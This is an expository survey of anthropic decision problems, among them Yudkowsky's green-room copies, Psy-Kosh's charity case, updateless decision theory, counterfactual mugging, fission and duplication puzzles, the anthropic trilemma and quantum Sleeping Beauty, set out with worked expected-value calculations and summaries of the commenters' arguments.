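A halfer who treats herself as a random draw from the copies in her world also arrives at 90%, because there are twenty copies either way. If she uses the Halfer Rule instead, she stays at 50%, since somebody wakes in a green room however the coin lands. An evidential theorist who follows that rule still calculates −20 and refuses.

The conflict arises even if the copies don't care about each other. In another version, they care only about how many paperclips exist, and accepting creates one paperclip after Heads and destroys three after Tails. The expected value of accepting is −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 for a copy who has seen green.

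Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think that an agent who could rewrite her own reasoning would stop treating the colour of her room as evidence about the coin. This made him uneasy, because someone who refuses to draw conclusions from her own experiences may have no way to rule out being a Boltzmann brain. Cosmologists use this term for a hypothetical brain that forms by chance out of scattered matter, complete with false memories, and lasts only a moment.

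### The same conflict with marbles

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that the case doesn't need copies. Suppose twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. A coin toss then determines which of two buckets they draw from. One holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble without seeing anyone else's, and everyone who draws green gets the offer. The payoffs are the same as before, so accepting has an expected value of −20 before the draw and +5.6 for someone who has drawn green.

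In this version, halfers have no reason to stay at 50%, because all twenty people exist however the coin lands and each had a definite chance of drawing green. An ordinary application of Bayes' theorem therefore gives 90%. If the conflict were a reason not to update on the colour of one's room, it would also be a reason not to update on the colour of a marble.

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the case with ten people who want to raise money for a charity. If a coin lands Heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands Tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether he is a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 after Heads and $1,000 after Tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

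Beforehand, a policy of saying "yea" is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550, so the group should agree to say "nay". But someone who learns that he is a decider becomes 90% confident of Tails. If he assumes that any other deciders will say the same as he does, "yea" now looks worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910.

The 90% is correct because, over many rounds, nine out of ten deciders are in groups of nine. But only half of the *rounds* have groups of nine, and the charity gets one donation per round. If everyone always says "yea", most deciders will have helped raise $1,000, but the average donation will be only $550.

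One commenter argued that a decider's mistake is to consider only the cases in which he is a decider. Half the time he is not, and then he is 90% confident of Heads and expects the policy of "yea" to raise 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. Averaging this with the $910 he expects as a decider gives $550. By leaving out the other cases, he selects the rounds in which "yea" tends to do well, as Conitzer's evidential theorist did in the white and black rooms.

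The conflict disappears if each copy's choice affects only her own bet. Suppose each copy in a green room is offered a bet that wins $1 on Heads and loses $3 on Tails. Always accepting is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 6 = +$6 beforehand, and a copy who has seen green values her bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +$0.60. She should use her 90% credence in Heads for this bet even if she refuses the group's deal.

### Choosing a rule for every observation

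Updateless decision theory resolves the conflict by following the plan. Wei Dai first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which models the agent as a computer program. The program's input contains everything the agent remembers and observes, and its output is her choice. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program in one or more places. The agent's program returns the same output wherever it runs with the same input.

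The agent may not know which world-program is the real one, so she gives each a weight. For each possible output, she works out what would happen in every world if her program returned it for her present input, then picks the output with the best weighted result. She doesn't first rule out worlds and rescale the weights of the rest. Worlds that her output can't affect add the same amount to every option, so they make no difference to her choice.

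Dai illustrated this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands Heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands Tails, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 after Heads. She starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves her with nothing after Heads and $10,100 after Tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. An updateless agent pays when the predictor tells her that the coin landed Heads, even though she knows she will get nothing back.

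An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In Dai's other example, the agent has to give the chance that each ball drawn from an urn will be red, starting with five red balls and five white ones. The best rule is to give the proportion of red balls among those that remain, so after one red ball she says 4/9. She behaves as if she had updated, because the best rule gives different answers after different draws.

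Similarly, suppose a friend who is right 90% of the time tells all twenty copies that the coin landed Heads. The policy of accepting after such a report is worth

$$\tfrac12\times 0.9\times 12-\tfrac12\times 0.1\times 52=+2.8$$

so an updateless agent in a green room accepts. The friend's report and the green walls are equally strong evidence for Heads, but they have different effects on the policy. If the coin lands Tails, the friend will usually say so, and all the copies will refuse. But two copies will always see green walls after Tails, and if they accept because of the walls, the group loses $52.

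Dai soon corrected the theory. As he recalled in a comment on *UDT1.01*, the original version chose the best output for the input the agent had actually received, whereas the corrected version chooses a whole policy. This matters when copies with different inputs need to do different things. Suppose two copies learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and each wins $10 if one presses button A and the other presses button B. Copy 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing which one copy 2 will press. But the policy "press A if you are number 1 and B if you are number 2" is better than "always press A". The reverse policy is just as good, so the copies also have to break the tie in the same way.

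McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the corrected version formally. Let $f$ be a mapping from inputs to outputs, $M(f,E)$ the probability that events will unfold as in history $E$ if the agent follows $f$, and $U(E)$ the value of that history. The agent finds the mapping with the highest

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and then does whatever it prescribes for the input she receives. In the green-room case, accepting on green scores −20 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. Her credence after waking plays no part in the calculation.

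Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that anthropic reasoning, or reasoning from one's own existence and position, first led him towards this approach. Sleeping Beauty is the first item in his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says informally that until Beauty learns whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she can act as if it were both, because she is choosing for all her copies at once. An agent who thinks this way also doesn't have to decide whether she is a Boltzmann brain. If she is one, her choices make almost no difference, so she can choose as if she were an ordinary person.

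### When nobody had the chance to promise

An agent can get the same result by making a promise beforehand. On the evening before the copying, the woman can resolve to refuse the deal, or she can sign a contract that penalises any copy who accepts it. She needs no special decision theory for this, because under both causal and evidential decision theory she should make a binding promise when it is worth more than leaving the choice open. But she has to know about the deal before the copying, and the promise has to bind her copies.

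Suppose instead that the researchers announce the deal only after the copies have seen their rooms, so no copy has promised anything. An updateless agent still refuses, because her choice doesn't depend on whether anyone adopted the policy earlier. An evidential thirder accepts.

The LessWrong entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the same gap in counterfactual mugging. Causal and evidential theorists would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but they refuse once they know they are the ones who have to pay. An updateless agent acts as if she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make, so she doesn't have to foresee each problem.

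A promise also reflects what its maker knew when she made it. Someone who first hears of the predictor's game after the coin has landed Heads has nothing to gain by promising to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she weighs the two results as she would have before learning which occurred.

*Anthropic decision theory* presents Armstrong's theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. Armstrong needed a further principle to cover the people in the incubator, who have no earlier self to make a promise. Dai's version of updateless decision theory needs only the prior probabilities and a description of what each policy would do.

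### Dividing the responsibility

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy could keep her credence of 90% and take less responsibility for the result. After Heads, she is one of 18 copies who brought it about, so she should count only 1/18 of it. After Tails, she is one of two and should count half. Accepting is then worth

$$0.9\times\tfrac{12}{18}-0.1\times\tfrac{52}{2}=0.6-2.6=-2$$

and she refuses. The same method gives −0.1 in the paperclip case. For Psy-Kosh's charity, commenters who divided the donation among the deciders got $110 for "yea" and $140 for "nay".

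These figures are the planner's figures divided by the expected number of deciders, which is 10 in the green-room case and 5 in the charity case. If $X(w)$ is the total result of accepting in world $w$, $n(w)$ the number of deciders there and $N$ their expected number, then

$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,n(w)}{N}\cdot\frac{X(w)}{n(w)}=\frac1N\sum_w P(w)\,X(w)$$

In forming her credences, the agent weights each world by the number of deciders in it, and she then divides her responsibility by the same number. The two factors cancel, so the method always agrees with the best plan when the deciders all face the same choice and act alike.

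Dividing responsibility this way is harder to justify. The deal needs unanimous consent, so any of the 18 copies could have stopped it, and each made a difference of $12 to the result, not just a 67-cent share. Yudkowsky's first reaction to the idea was distaste. If the only reason for dividing by $n(w)$ is that it cancels the same factor in the credence, the agent might as well use the planner's calculation directly.

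### What one copy can change

A causal theorist looks at the effect of her own vote, so she needs to know what the others will do. In the charity case, a decider who is 90% confident of Tails expects these donations:

| | He says "yea" | He says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Any other deciders say "yea" | $910 | $70 |
| Any other deciders say "nay" | $10 | $700 |

If he expects the others to say "nay", he should say it too, since "yea" would raise money only if he were the sole decider. If he expects them to say "yea", he should also say "yea", since "nay" would probably prevent a $1,000 donation. Both policies therefore pass the causal test, although one raises $150 less on average. The evidential theorist instead compares the $910 and $700 in opposite corners of the table.

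The copies in green rooms are in a similar position. If a copy expects the others to refuse, her vote changes nothing, because there is always at least one other copy in a green room. If she expects them to accept, her vote completes the agreement, which is worth exactly the +5.6 she calculated after waking. So that figure is the correct answer to a causal question, but only for a copy who already expects all the others to accept.

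We can see how the worse policy survives by letting each copy accept with probability $q$, independently of the others. Judged beforehand, the policy is worth

$$V(q)=6q^{18}-26q^2$$

This is 0 at $q=0$, falls to about −21.1 at $q=0.955$, and then rises slightly to −20 at $q=1$. Copies who expect each other to accept less than 95.5% of the time will prefer to refuse, which moves them towards the best policy, $q=0$. If they expect a higher rate, they will prefer to accept and will end up at the bad policy, $q=1$. The slope at $q=1$ is 56, which is 5.6 times the expected number of green rooms. The causal test and the planner's curve are related in the same way in the absent-minded driver's case.

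Yudkowsky suggested fining everyone $50 if their answers conflict, to help causal theorists coordinate. The fine gives a copy a reason to refuse when she expects the others to refuse, but it also makes her more reluctant to refuse when she expects them to accept. Causal theory alone doesn't determine which policy the copies should expect.

### In defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends combining evidential theory with credences that respond to one's own position, the combination that does worst in these examples. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who uses it may follow a policy that looks bad in advance, but denies that this shows her beliefs or choices to be irrational.

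His main example is Briggs's Dutch book against the evidential thirder. The thirder bets 15 on Heads on Sunday, then risks 20 to win 5 on Tails at each waking, and loses about 5 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she will see that the bets together guarantee a loss, and by her own theory she will commit herself not to take them all. If she can't, she has to choose on waking with the evidence and options she has then, and by her own reckoning the waking bet is worth taking. Whether she took another bet on Sunday is irrelevant, because she can't undo it. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging she would pay if she had committed herself before the toss, and refuse if she had not.

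The first half of this answer works only if she can bind herself, because foresight alone doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose she knows on Sunday that she will take the waking bets. If she turns down the Sunday bet, she will lose 20 on Heads and win 10 on Tails, an average loss of 5. If she takes it, she will lose 5 for certain. She has no reason to turn it down, so DiGiovanni has to say that a perfectly rational person may foresee the loss and still not avoid it.

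He is willing to say so, and cites Brian Hedden's defence of time-slice rationality, the view that Builes also started from. Everyone agrees that several people can each act rationally and together produce a result that all of them dislike. Hedden argued that a Dutch book spread over time shows irrationality only if we assume that this can't also happen with one person's successive selves, and people who accept time-slice rationality reject that assumption.

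This reply seems to cover Psy-Kosh's ten people even more easily, since they really are different people. But groups usually end up with results that all their members dislike because the members want different things, and these ten all want the charity to get as much as possible. Each decider also treats his choice as a sign of what the other deciders will do. On DiGiovanni's view he should still say "yea", because his evidence rules out the cases in which somebody else was the sole decider. An updateless agent counts those cases, since the sole decider in them would have reasoned the same way. DiGiovanni sees no reason to care about results in worlds he knows are not actual. In Yudkowsky's original version, such a world may not even be possible, because the "coin" was an unknown binary digit of pi.

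DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs for the sake of the bets they lead to. Briggs paired thirding with causal theory and halfing with evidential theory, but someone may be unsure which decision theory is right. If she chose her beliefs this way, she would have to adjust her confidence in Heads to match her confidence in evidential theory, and adjust it again if she became more selfish. He thinks it would be bizarre for her opinion about a coin to depend on these things. Giving up the update also doesn't always protect an evidential theorist. Halfers are also exploitable in Conitzer's coloured rooms, and a selfish person who doesn't update will bet badly in cases like Dai's, where 99 people out of 100 hear the truth about a coin.

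A critic in the discussion of the post compared the combination to mixing purple paint by two methods at once. One method adds the red before the blue and the other adds it after, so a painter who does both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. The critic argued that Beauty can likewise allow for the second waking in her credence or in her winnings, but not in both. DiGiovanni replied that this comparison assumes credences and decision theories have a common purpose, whereas a credence is supposed to fit the evidence, a decision theory is supposed to pick the right act, and neither is meant to reproduce Sunday's plan.

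DiGiovanni discusses an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the double counting becomes extreme. Suppose 100 people with the same goals each check a mathematical statement that they think is 50% likely to be true, using calculators that give the wrong answer 1% of the time. A person whose calculator shows "true" is now 99% confident. If she bets that the statement is true, she also expects 99 people to win if she is right and only one to lose if she is wrong. She will therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1, whereas the best policy in advance would be to risk no more than $99. Christiano thought it clear that her odds should correspond to 99%. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes the point of a belief is to set one's odds.

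He also gives a reason for updating that has nothing to do with bets. Suppose a person knows everything about a possible world except which of its observers she would be. If "I" names a particular person, only that person's position could be hers. He has some sympathy for this view, which leads towards halfing. But "I" might mean whoever has this first-person perspective, which could equally have belonged to any observer in that world. Ordinary conditioning then leads either to thirding or to a version of the self-sampling assumption that counts all observers, and both give the copy in a green room a credence of 90%. He finds the second reading plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it, and he is puzzled that so many people are confident about these questions.

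Dai asked DiGiovanni which earlier beliefs an updateless agent should use. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who decides to become updateless should use the beliefs she has that day, because the decision is justified by how much it will help her from then on. Dai asked why she shouldn't go back further. If she had understood the idea at fifteen, she would have made the same resolution with the beliefs she had then, and she could now choose to act as if she had. DiGiovanni answered that she has no mistake to correct, since her fifteen-year-old self is not the one deciding. Dai was unsure of the right answer and thought that further arguments might still change it.

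## Being copied compared with tossing a coin

In the example of the green and red rooms, a coin toss decided the colours before anyone woke, and all the copies shared its result. A machine can also make two copies of a person without involving chance. Someone about to enter the machine may still feel that she has an even chance of waking up as either copy, but it is not obvious that she should trust this feeling, or that she should choose as if a coin were about to be tossed.

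### A messenger in a pit

In *Duplication versus probability*, Armstrong imagines a messenger who falls into a deep hole while carrying urgent news to his general. A lever at the bottom will create a duplicate of him outside the hole. He can instead break the lever open and use its wiring as a rope, which gives him a 50% chance of climbing out. A commenter pointed out that the lever must destroy itself when he pulls it, because otherwise he could pull it first and then try to climb out.

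If the messenger cares most about delivering the message, he should pull the lever, because his duplicate is then certain to deliver it, whereas the climb fails half the time. If the lever instead gave him a 50-50 chance of ending up at the top or the bottom of the hole, it would be the same gamble as the climb, and he would have no reason to prefer it. Armstrong allows that a selfish messenger might see pulling the lever and climbing as equivalent.

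Armstrong added in the comments that this preference would violate the independence axiom if duplication were a probability. The axiom is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. For any outcomes $A$, $B$ and $C$ and any probability $p$ above zero, it requires that

$$A\succ B\iff pA+(1-p)C\;\succ\;pB+(1-p)C$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Both gambles give $C$ with the same probability, so $C$ should not affect the choice between them.

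To see the violation, let $A$ and $C$ both be "outside", let $B$ be "in the hole", and let $p$ be 1/2. The messenger prefers $A$ to $B$, so the axiom requires him to prefer being outside for certain to an even mixture of outside and in the hole. If pulling the lever were such a mixture, he would have to prefer being outside to pulling it. But he is indifferent, because the message gets through either way. He can satisfy the axiom if he treats pulling the lever as having one certain outcome, in which one man is outside and another is in the hole.

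Dai explains in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* why the axiom fits possible worlds better than places. Only one possible world is actual, so what would have happened in the others needn't affect how good the actual one is. But two places in one world both exist, and what someone wants in one may depend on what happens in the other.

In his example, someone copies a woman in her sleep, and she and her copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Only one vaccine works, and she has no idea which. She wants at least one of the two women to get the working vaccine, so she should press C. If both women press C, they always succeed, but if both press A, or both press B, they succeed only half the time. Yet if being the original is treated as just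 an even chance, C is a coin toss between A and B. She is indifferent between A and B, so the axiom would make her indifferent among all three buttons.

Dai concluded that "the probability of being at a location" needs a role in some wider decision theory. Until it has one, he thought, it is not completely clear what people are arguing about in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Three ways to award a prize

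Suppose a machine will split a woman into two copies tonight, and each copy may win a prize. The organisers could toss one coin before the split and give prizes to both copies or neither. They could toss a separate coin for each copy after the split. Or they could toss no coin and give the prize to whichever copy wakes in the left-hand room.

| | One shared toss | Separate tosses | No toss |
|---|---|---|---|
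| No winner | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One winner | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two winners | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Expected number of winners | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one winner | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

A copy who has just woken, and who thinks it equally likely that she is in either room, gives herself an even chance of the prize under all three arrangements. But the woman choosing between them beforehand may have a strong preference. Say that having no winner is worth 0 to her, one winner is worth $v$, and two winners are worth 1. The arrangements are then worth

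$$\tfrac12,\qquad \tfrac14+\tfrac v2,\qquad v$$

in the order of the table. They are equal only if $v=1/2$, which means that a second winner adds as much as the first. This is true of the adder and the averager in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, so both are indifferent. The messenger needs only one success, so his $v$ is 1 and he prefers no toss. If the prizes are two keys that open a safe only when used together, $v$ is 0 and the shared toss is best. It is also best for someone who would hate to see one copy envy the other. Separate tosses always come halfway between the other two.

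A selfish woman who expects to become one copy or the other, with even chances, is also indifferent. Tappenden (2010), in *Expectancy and rational action prior to personal fission*, argues that someone about to divide can, with some qualification, reasonably act as if she faced alternative outcomes with precise probabilities. In an earlier paper, *Sider's stage theory and expectancy prior to personal fission*, he claimed that her bets for personal gain should be exactly the same as in an equivalent game of chance. On the view he was examining, she should expect to have both experiences at once, as two distinct people, and he did not claim that she is unsure what will happen. His claim is about selfish bets, so it is compatible with Armstrong's about the messenger, who isn't betting for himself.

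### Sky or dirt?

Armstrong thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the messenger should expect to see sky or dirt after pulling the lever. One man is in the hole before the lever moves and two men exist afterwards, and the messenger already knows everything that will happen to them.

If both men keep their eyes shut for ten seconds, each seems to be in real doubt about whether he is at the top or the bottom, and 1/2 seems the natural credence for each. Armstrong replies that two men who think identical thoughts are for all practical purposes one agent. He also asks what happens to these credences if the lever makes one copy at first and a million more five seconds later. If each man divides his credence equally among everyone he might be, his credence in being at the bottom falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000,002 after five seconds, although he has seen and heard nothing new. If he stays at 1/2, he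 thinks the bottom is as likely as the top even though all but one of the people who share his experience are at the top.

A commenter was happy with the sudden fall. He would decide beforehand that all his copies should think "I am above" throughout. Half of them would be wrong for the first five seconds, and about one in a million after that. If someone paid each copy for a correct answer, almost all of them would be paid. This policy is good for someone who wants as many copies as possible to be right, but Armstrong asked what any one copy should expect.

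The order of copying raises a similar problem. In a discussion of *The I-Less Eye*, a commenter considered a hundred Joes, only one of whom is the original. Dividing credence equally gives each Joe a 1% chance of being the original. But if a machine copies Joe once and then copies only the latest copy each time, Joe seems to keep the 50% chance he had after the first copying. The first copy would be left with 25%, the next with 12.5%, and so on. The hundred Joes would then have very different chances, even though they have the same memories and none of them can see the order in which they were copied.

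Sometimes the copies can find out which of them is the original. A commenter on *Anthropics: A Short Note on the Fission Riddle* imagined a device that copies everything about him except the tattoo on the back of his neck. After the first copying, each man is 50% confident that he has the tattoo. The next day, the device copies only the man who has it, so he learns that he has it when he is sent back to the machine, and the man who stays at home learns that he doesn't. After the second copying, the two men who come out of the machine are each 50% confident again. Nobody ever needs a credence of 1/3, even though there are now three men.

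On another view, the answer depends on how the copies come about. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* argues that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone you divide into, because you become that person, but not the experiences of a replica. Armstrong's lever leaves the messenger where he is and builds another man above him. On this view, the messenger should expect to see dirt, so he should try the climb if he is selfish, but should still pull the lever if he cares about the message.

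### Winning the lottery by making copies

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) shows what can go wrong if a person expects to be each copy with equal probability. He begins with someone who will have one successor who sees red and another who sees green. It seems that she should anticipate each colour with 50% probability. He then supposes that three copies of a person have three times as much experience as one, and that copies can merge as well as divide.

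Now take a person who runs as a computer program and buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. She suspends herself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If it loses, she simply wakes up. Weighting each result by the number of copies gives her a probability of winning of

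$$\frac{10^{-9}\times10^{12}}{10^{-9}\times10^{12}+1}\approx 0.999$$

so she should expect to see that she has won. Once she has won, merging with her copies won't make her lose.

Yudkowsky considers five responses and is not satisfied with any of them:

- She could accept that the trick works, and that a little computing power lets her steer her experiences into a chosen future.
- She could follow Bostrom, who suggested that she should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This breaks an ordinary law of probability. A winner at five seconds is still a winner at fifteen, and a loser is still a loser, so the two probabilities should be equal. Instead one is 0.999 and the other is one in a billion.
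- She could deny that anyone has a personal future to anticipate. In five seconds there will be a Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, and neither will be the present Yudkowsky in any special sense. He doubted that a selfish person could jump off a cliff in comfort because somebody else would hit the ground.
- She could deny that extra copies add any weight. But in a large enough universe every possible experience occurs somewhere, and a chaotic one would then count as much as an orderly one. She might also revive the trick by having each copy see a slightly different detail and forget it before merging.
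- She could point to quantum branching, where dividing and merging leave the total weight unchanged. Yudkowsky did not see how to write a similar rule for computer programs.

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong replaced the feeling of anticipation with choices about chocolate bars. He assumed an ordinary lottery with odds of a million to one, thirding credences, and a person who cares about the average welfare of his future copies until the copying, and mainly about himself afterwards. Before the draw, this person would not give up one bar so that his merged successor could have two if he wins. After the draw, if he doesn't know the result, he is almost certain that he is one of the trillion winning copies, so he would make that trade. His earlier self would have paid to prevent it, because he expected to lose both the lottery and the bar, and someone could make money from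 this reversal.

Armstrong's choices follow the same pattern as Bostrom's suggestion, and he took the exploitable reversal as proof that his intuitions were wrong. A commenter was less worried and compared the copies to a person with temporary amnesia, who may also turn down a good deal because he has forgotten something. On this view, such losses are limited and don't show inconsistent values.

Dai raised a question about copying and probability on a mailing list in 1997. He spent years trying to make sense of probabilities of future experience, then decided that they should play no part in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves. He saw that this leaves a gap, because people state many of their wishes in terms of what they expect to experience. If someone is going to torture you in an hour, should you first make as many copies of yourself as you can, none of whom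 will be tortured? With 9,999 copies, your chance of being the victim seems to fall to 1 in 10,000, but there is still exactly one victim. When a reader asked about the puzzle in about 2021, twelve years after Yudkowsky's post, Dai knew of no significant progress.

### No probability at all

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer dadadarren rejects the 50% that Yudkowsky's argument starts from. In *The First-Person Perspective Is Not a Random Sample*, an alien splits a sleeper down the middle and completes each half with a perfect copy of the missing side. On waking, the sleeper asks how likely it is that his left half is the old one. According to dadadarren, the question has no numerical answer, because each man simply is who he is. Most people would answer 1/2, since one of the two men has the old left half, but dadadarren says this treats "I" as the result of a random draw that never took place.

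The same post contrasts two incubators. One creates a person in each of 100 numbered rooms, and the other creates 100 people and then assigns them to the rooms at random. A person in the second incubator has a 1% chance of being in room 53 because an actual random process put her in her room, but a person in the first has no such probability.

A commenter tested this view with two games. In the first, the alien splits you once, and you win $1,000 for correctly saying "I am the left copy" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not". In the second, the alien splits you twice, and the same prizes depend on whether you are one particular copy of the four. The commenter would claim to be the left copy in the first game and deny being the particular copy in the second. In the second game, denying is worth 3/4 × $999, or about $749, and claiming is worth $250. In dadadarren's view, neither answer is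 better for someone who wants only his own money, although the commenter's answers earn more for the copies as a group.

The commenter then supposed that the prizes come from two machines, and that the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. The coin lands Tails, so the machines stay where they were. Now dadadarren would calculate in the usual way, because a random process has settled which machine is in front of him. The toss changes nothing, so it is odd that it should turn a question with no right answer into an easy one. Someone who divides credence equally between the copies gives the same answer with or without the toss.

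Adlam (2024) defends a related view in *Against Self-Location*. When she wakes without an alarm, the time depends on a physical process, her own sleep, and her credences about the time can reflect what she knows about that process. No comparable process determines whether someone is Dr. Evil or his duplicate. She argues that credences in such cases only express how much the agent cares about each of the people she might be, and that rationality doesn't dictate how much she should care about each.

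In one of Adlam's examples, five copies of a woman receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each is fed in proportion to her number for a year while unconscious. When they wake up, they bet on their own numbers before they can feel how heavy they are. If all five count equally, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. But if they value winnings in proportion to the winner's body mass, they should bet on 10, as long as that copy ends up more than twice as heavy as a copy who received a 1. Few people would value winnings this way, but Adlam argues that no experiment could show that those who did had the wrong credences.

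*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) gives a reason for equal division. The expected fraction of observers who predict correctly is highest if each reasons as though she were chosen at random from all those with the same experience. Adlam's argument applies here too, because the aim of maximizing that fraction already counts every observer equally. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objected to Elga's rule for a different reason. He thought such rules usually confuse uncertainty with risk by treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are even.

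Giving the copies unequal credences also causes problems. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider people who give more credence to being ordinary observers than to being deceived ones, to avoid concluding that they are Boltzmann brains. In one case, a person sees a green room on Monday and then dies. Researchers toss a fair coin, and on Tuesday a new person sees a white room under green light if it landed Heads, or a really green room if it landed Tails. Suppose that being deceived gets a tenth of the usual weight, and that someone who knows it is Monday should consider the coin fair. The weights are then 1 + 0.1 for Heads and 1 + 1 for Tails, so a person who doesn't know the day has a credence of only 35% in Heads. This is the thirder's problem again, but here both results lead to the same number of people. Someone who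 assigns no credences to copies avoids this problem, but also can't answer whether she is deceived.

### What the copies remember

We can check a coin's probability by tossing it many times. In *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren denies that copying allows a similar test. If a scientist clones you every night, and you learn each day whether you were the original or the clone that time, nothing makes the fraction of times you were the original approach one half.

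Commenters replied by counting how many people end up with each tally. After $n$ nights there are $2^n$ people, and the number who have been the original exactly $k$ times is $\binom nk$, the same as the number of ways to get $k$ Heads in $n$ tosses. After 100 nights, about 96% have been the original between 40 and 60 times. After 1,000 nights, more than 99% have been the original between 450 and 550 times. Almost all therefore remember a history that looks like a series of fair coin tosses. One person has been the original every night, but the commenters thought that she should still expect a 50% chance of being the original the next time, because she knows how the cloning works.

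According to dadadarren, these figures describe the whole group, and one person can base her expectations on them only if she is a random member of it. On this view, someone who has been the original every night can't even say that something improbable happened to her. A commenter answered that the same doubt could apply to coins. If you and Bob always get opposite results, one of you may also have a long run of bad luck, and nobody thinks this undermines the odds. But you can say in advance whose coin you are asking about, whereas before the cloning there is only one person to refer to.

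The count also depends on what happens to the copies. If the scientist destroyed the clone every morning, everyone still alive would remember being the original every time. The records would give even odds only if they included the destroyed clones. The same problem arises in Yudkowsky's lottery, where copies are merged.

Copying can differ from a coin toss even when all the copies survive and their records look random. Suppose the organisers of the prize split everyone again each night for ten nights, awarding new prizes by the same method each time. Under any of the three arrangements, most people's records are likely to look like those of someone tossing a fair coin, so nobody could tell from her own record which method the organisers used. The expected number of people who have won every night is also 1 in each case. But the chance that at least one person has done so is 1/1,024 with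 one shared toss a night, about 26% with separate tosses, and 100% with no toss.

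## Sleeping Beauty with a quantum coin that splits the world

If a quantum measurement replaces Beauty's coin, then on the many-worlds view all three of her possible wakings happen. The spin-up branch counts as Heads and contains one waking, and the spin-down branch counts as Tails and contains two. When Beauty wakes, she may know all of this and be unsure only which of the three wakings she is experiencing.

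Each branch has a weight, which is the square of a number called its amplitude. Physicists predict results with the Born rule, which sets the probability of a result equal to the weight of its branch. Here both branches have a weight of 1/2, and supporters of many worlds, often called Everettians after the physicist Hugh Everett, agree that an observer should give each result a probability of 1/2 before the measurement. Why weights should guide someone who expects every result to occur is a separate question.

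### A second coin after Tails

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis argued that Everettians must answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty. (He is not the David Lewis who first defended that answer.) He began with a simplified case without a coin, in which researchers tell a woman on Sunday that they will wake her on both Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory of Monday in between. He compared her with an observer who measures a spin while blindfolded. Each has two later selves who remember being her but don't share each other's memories. The woman's later selves don't know which day it is, and the observer's don't know which result their branch contains. In both cases, each later self gives the two possibilities a credence of 1/2 each.

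On Sunday, the woman is certain that she will wake on Monday and on Tuesday. The observer is just as certain that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", yet Everettians say that she should give "I will see up" a probability of 1/2. Lewis saw no good reason to treat the two cases differently. If the observer reasoned like the woman, she would give each result a probability of 1, which contradicts the Born rule. An Everettian must therefore say that the woman should reason like the observer, as if a fair coin toss determined which of the two days she will wake on.

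In the full problem, this amounts to tossing a second coin after Tails to choose the day. Beauty then expects to wake once however the first coin lands, and her three possible wakings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Nobody would be a thirder about this version, because Tails no longer leads to extra wakings. Lewis concluded that thirders must reject many worlds and that Everettians must be halfers, whether the first coin is ordinary or quantum. According to Zhang, Lewis prefers 1/3, which would make the argument a problem for many worlds.

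Some Everettians deny that the observer is uncertain before the measurement. Hilary Greaves and David Papineau hold that her probabilities express how much she cares about each successor. Lewis answered that she must still behave exactly as if she were uncertain, so a Beauty who follows the same theory should accept an even bet on Heads when she wakes.

However, the bets show that the two versions are not equivalent. Suppose she bets 10 dollars on Heads each time she wakes. With a second coin, she never bets more than once in any branch, and the policy is worth

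$$\tfrac12\times10-\tfrac14\times10-\tfrac14\times10=0$$

In the original version, she loses twice in the same branch after Tails, and the policy is worth −5, as it was with Hitchcock's waking bet. An Everettian has as much reason as anyone else to count both losses. This weakens the claim that she must act as if there were a second coin, but it doesn't show that her credence should be 1/3, since an evidential halfer also refuses the bet.

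### Days and branches

Papineau and Durà-Vilà replied in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009) that an Everettian has no reason to replace the Monday and Tuesday wakings with a coin toss. Everettians give probabilities below 1 to results that occur in different branches, but after Tails both wakings are sure to happen in the same branch. An Everettian can therefore approach Sleeping Beauty like anyone else and be a thirder if the usual arguments persuade her.

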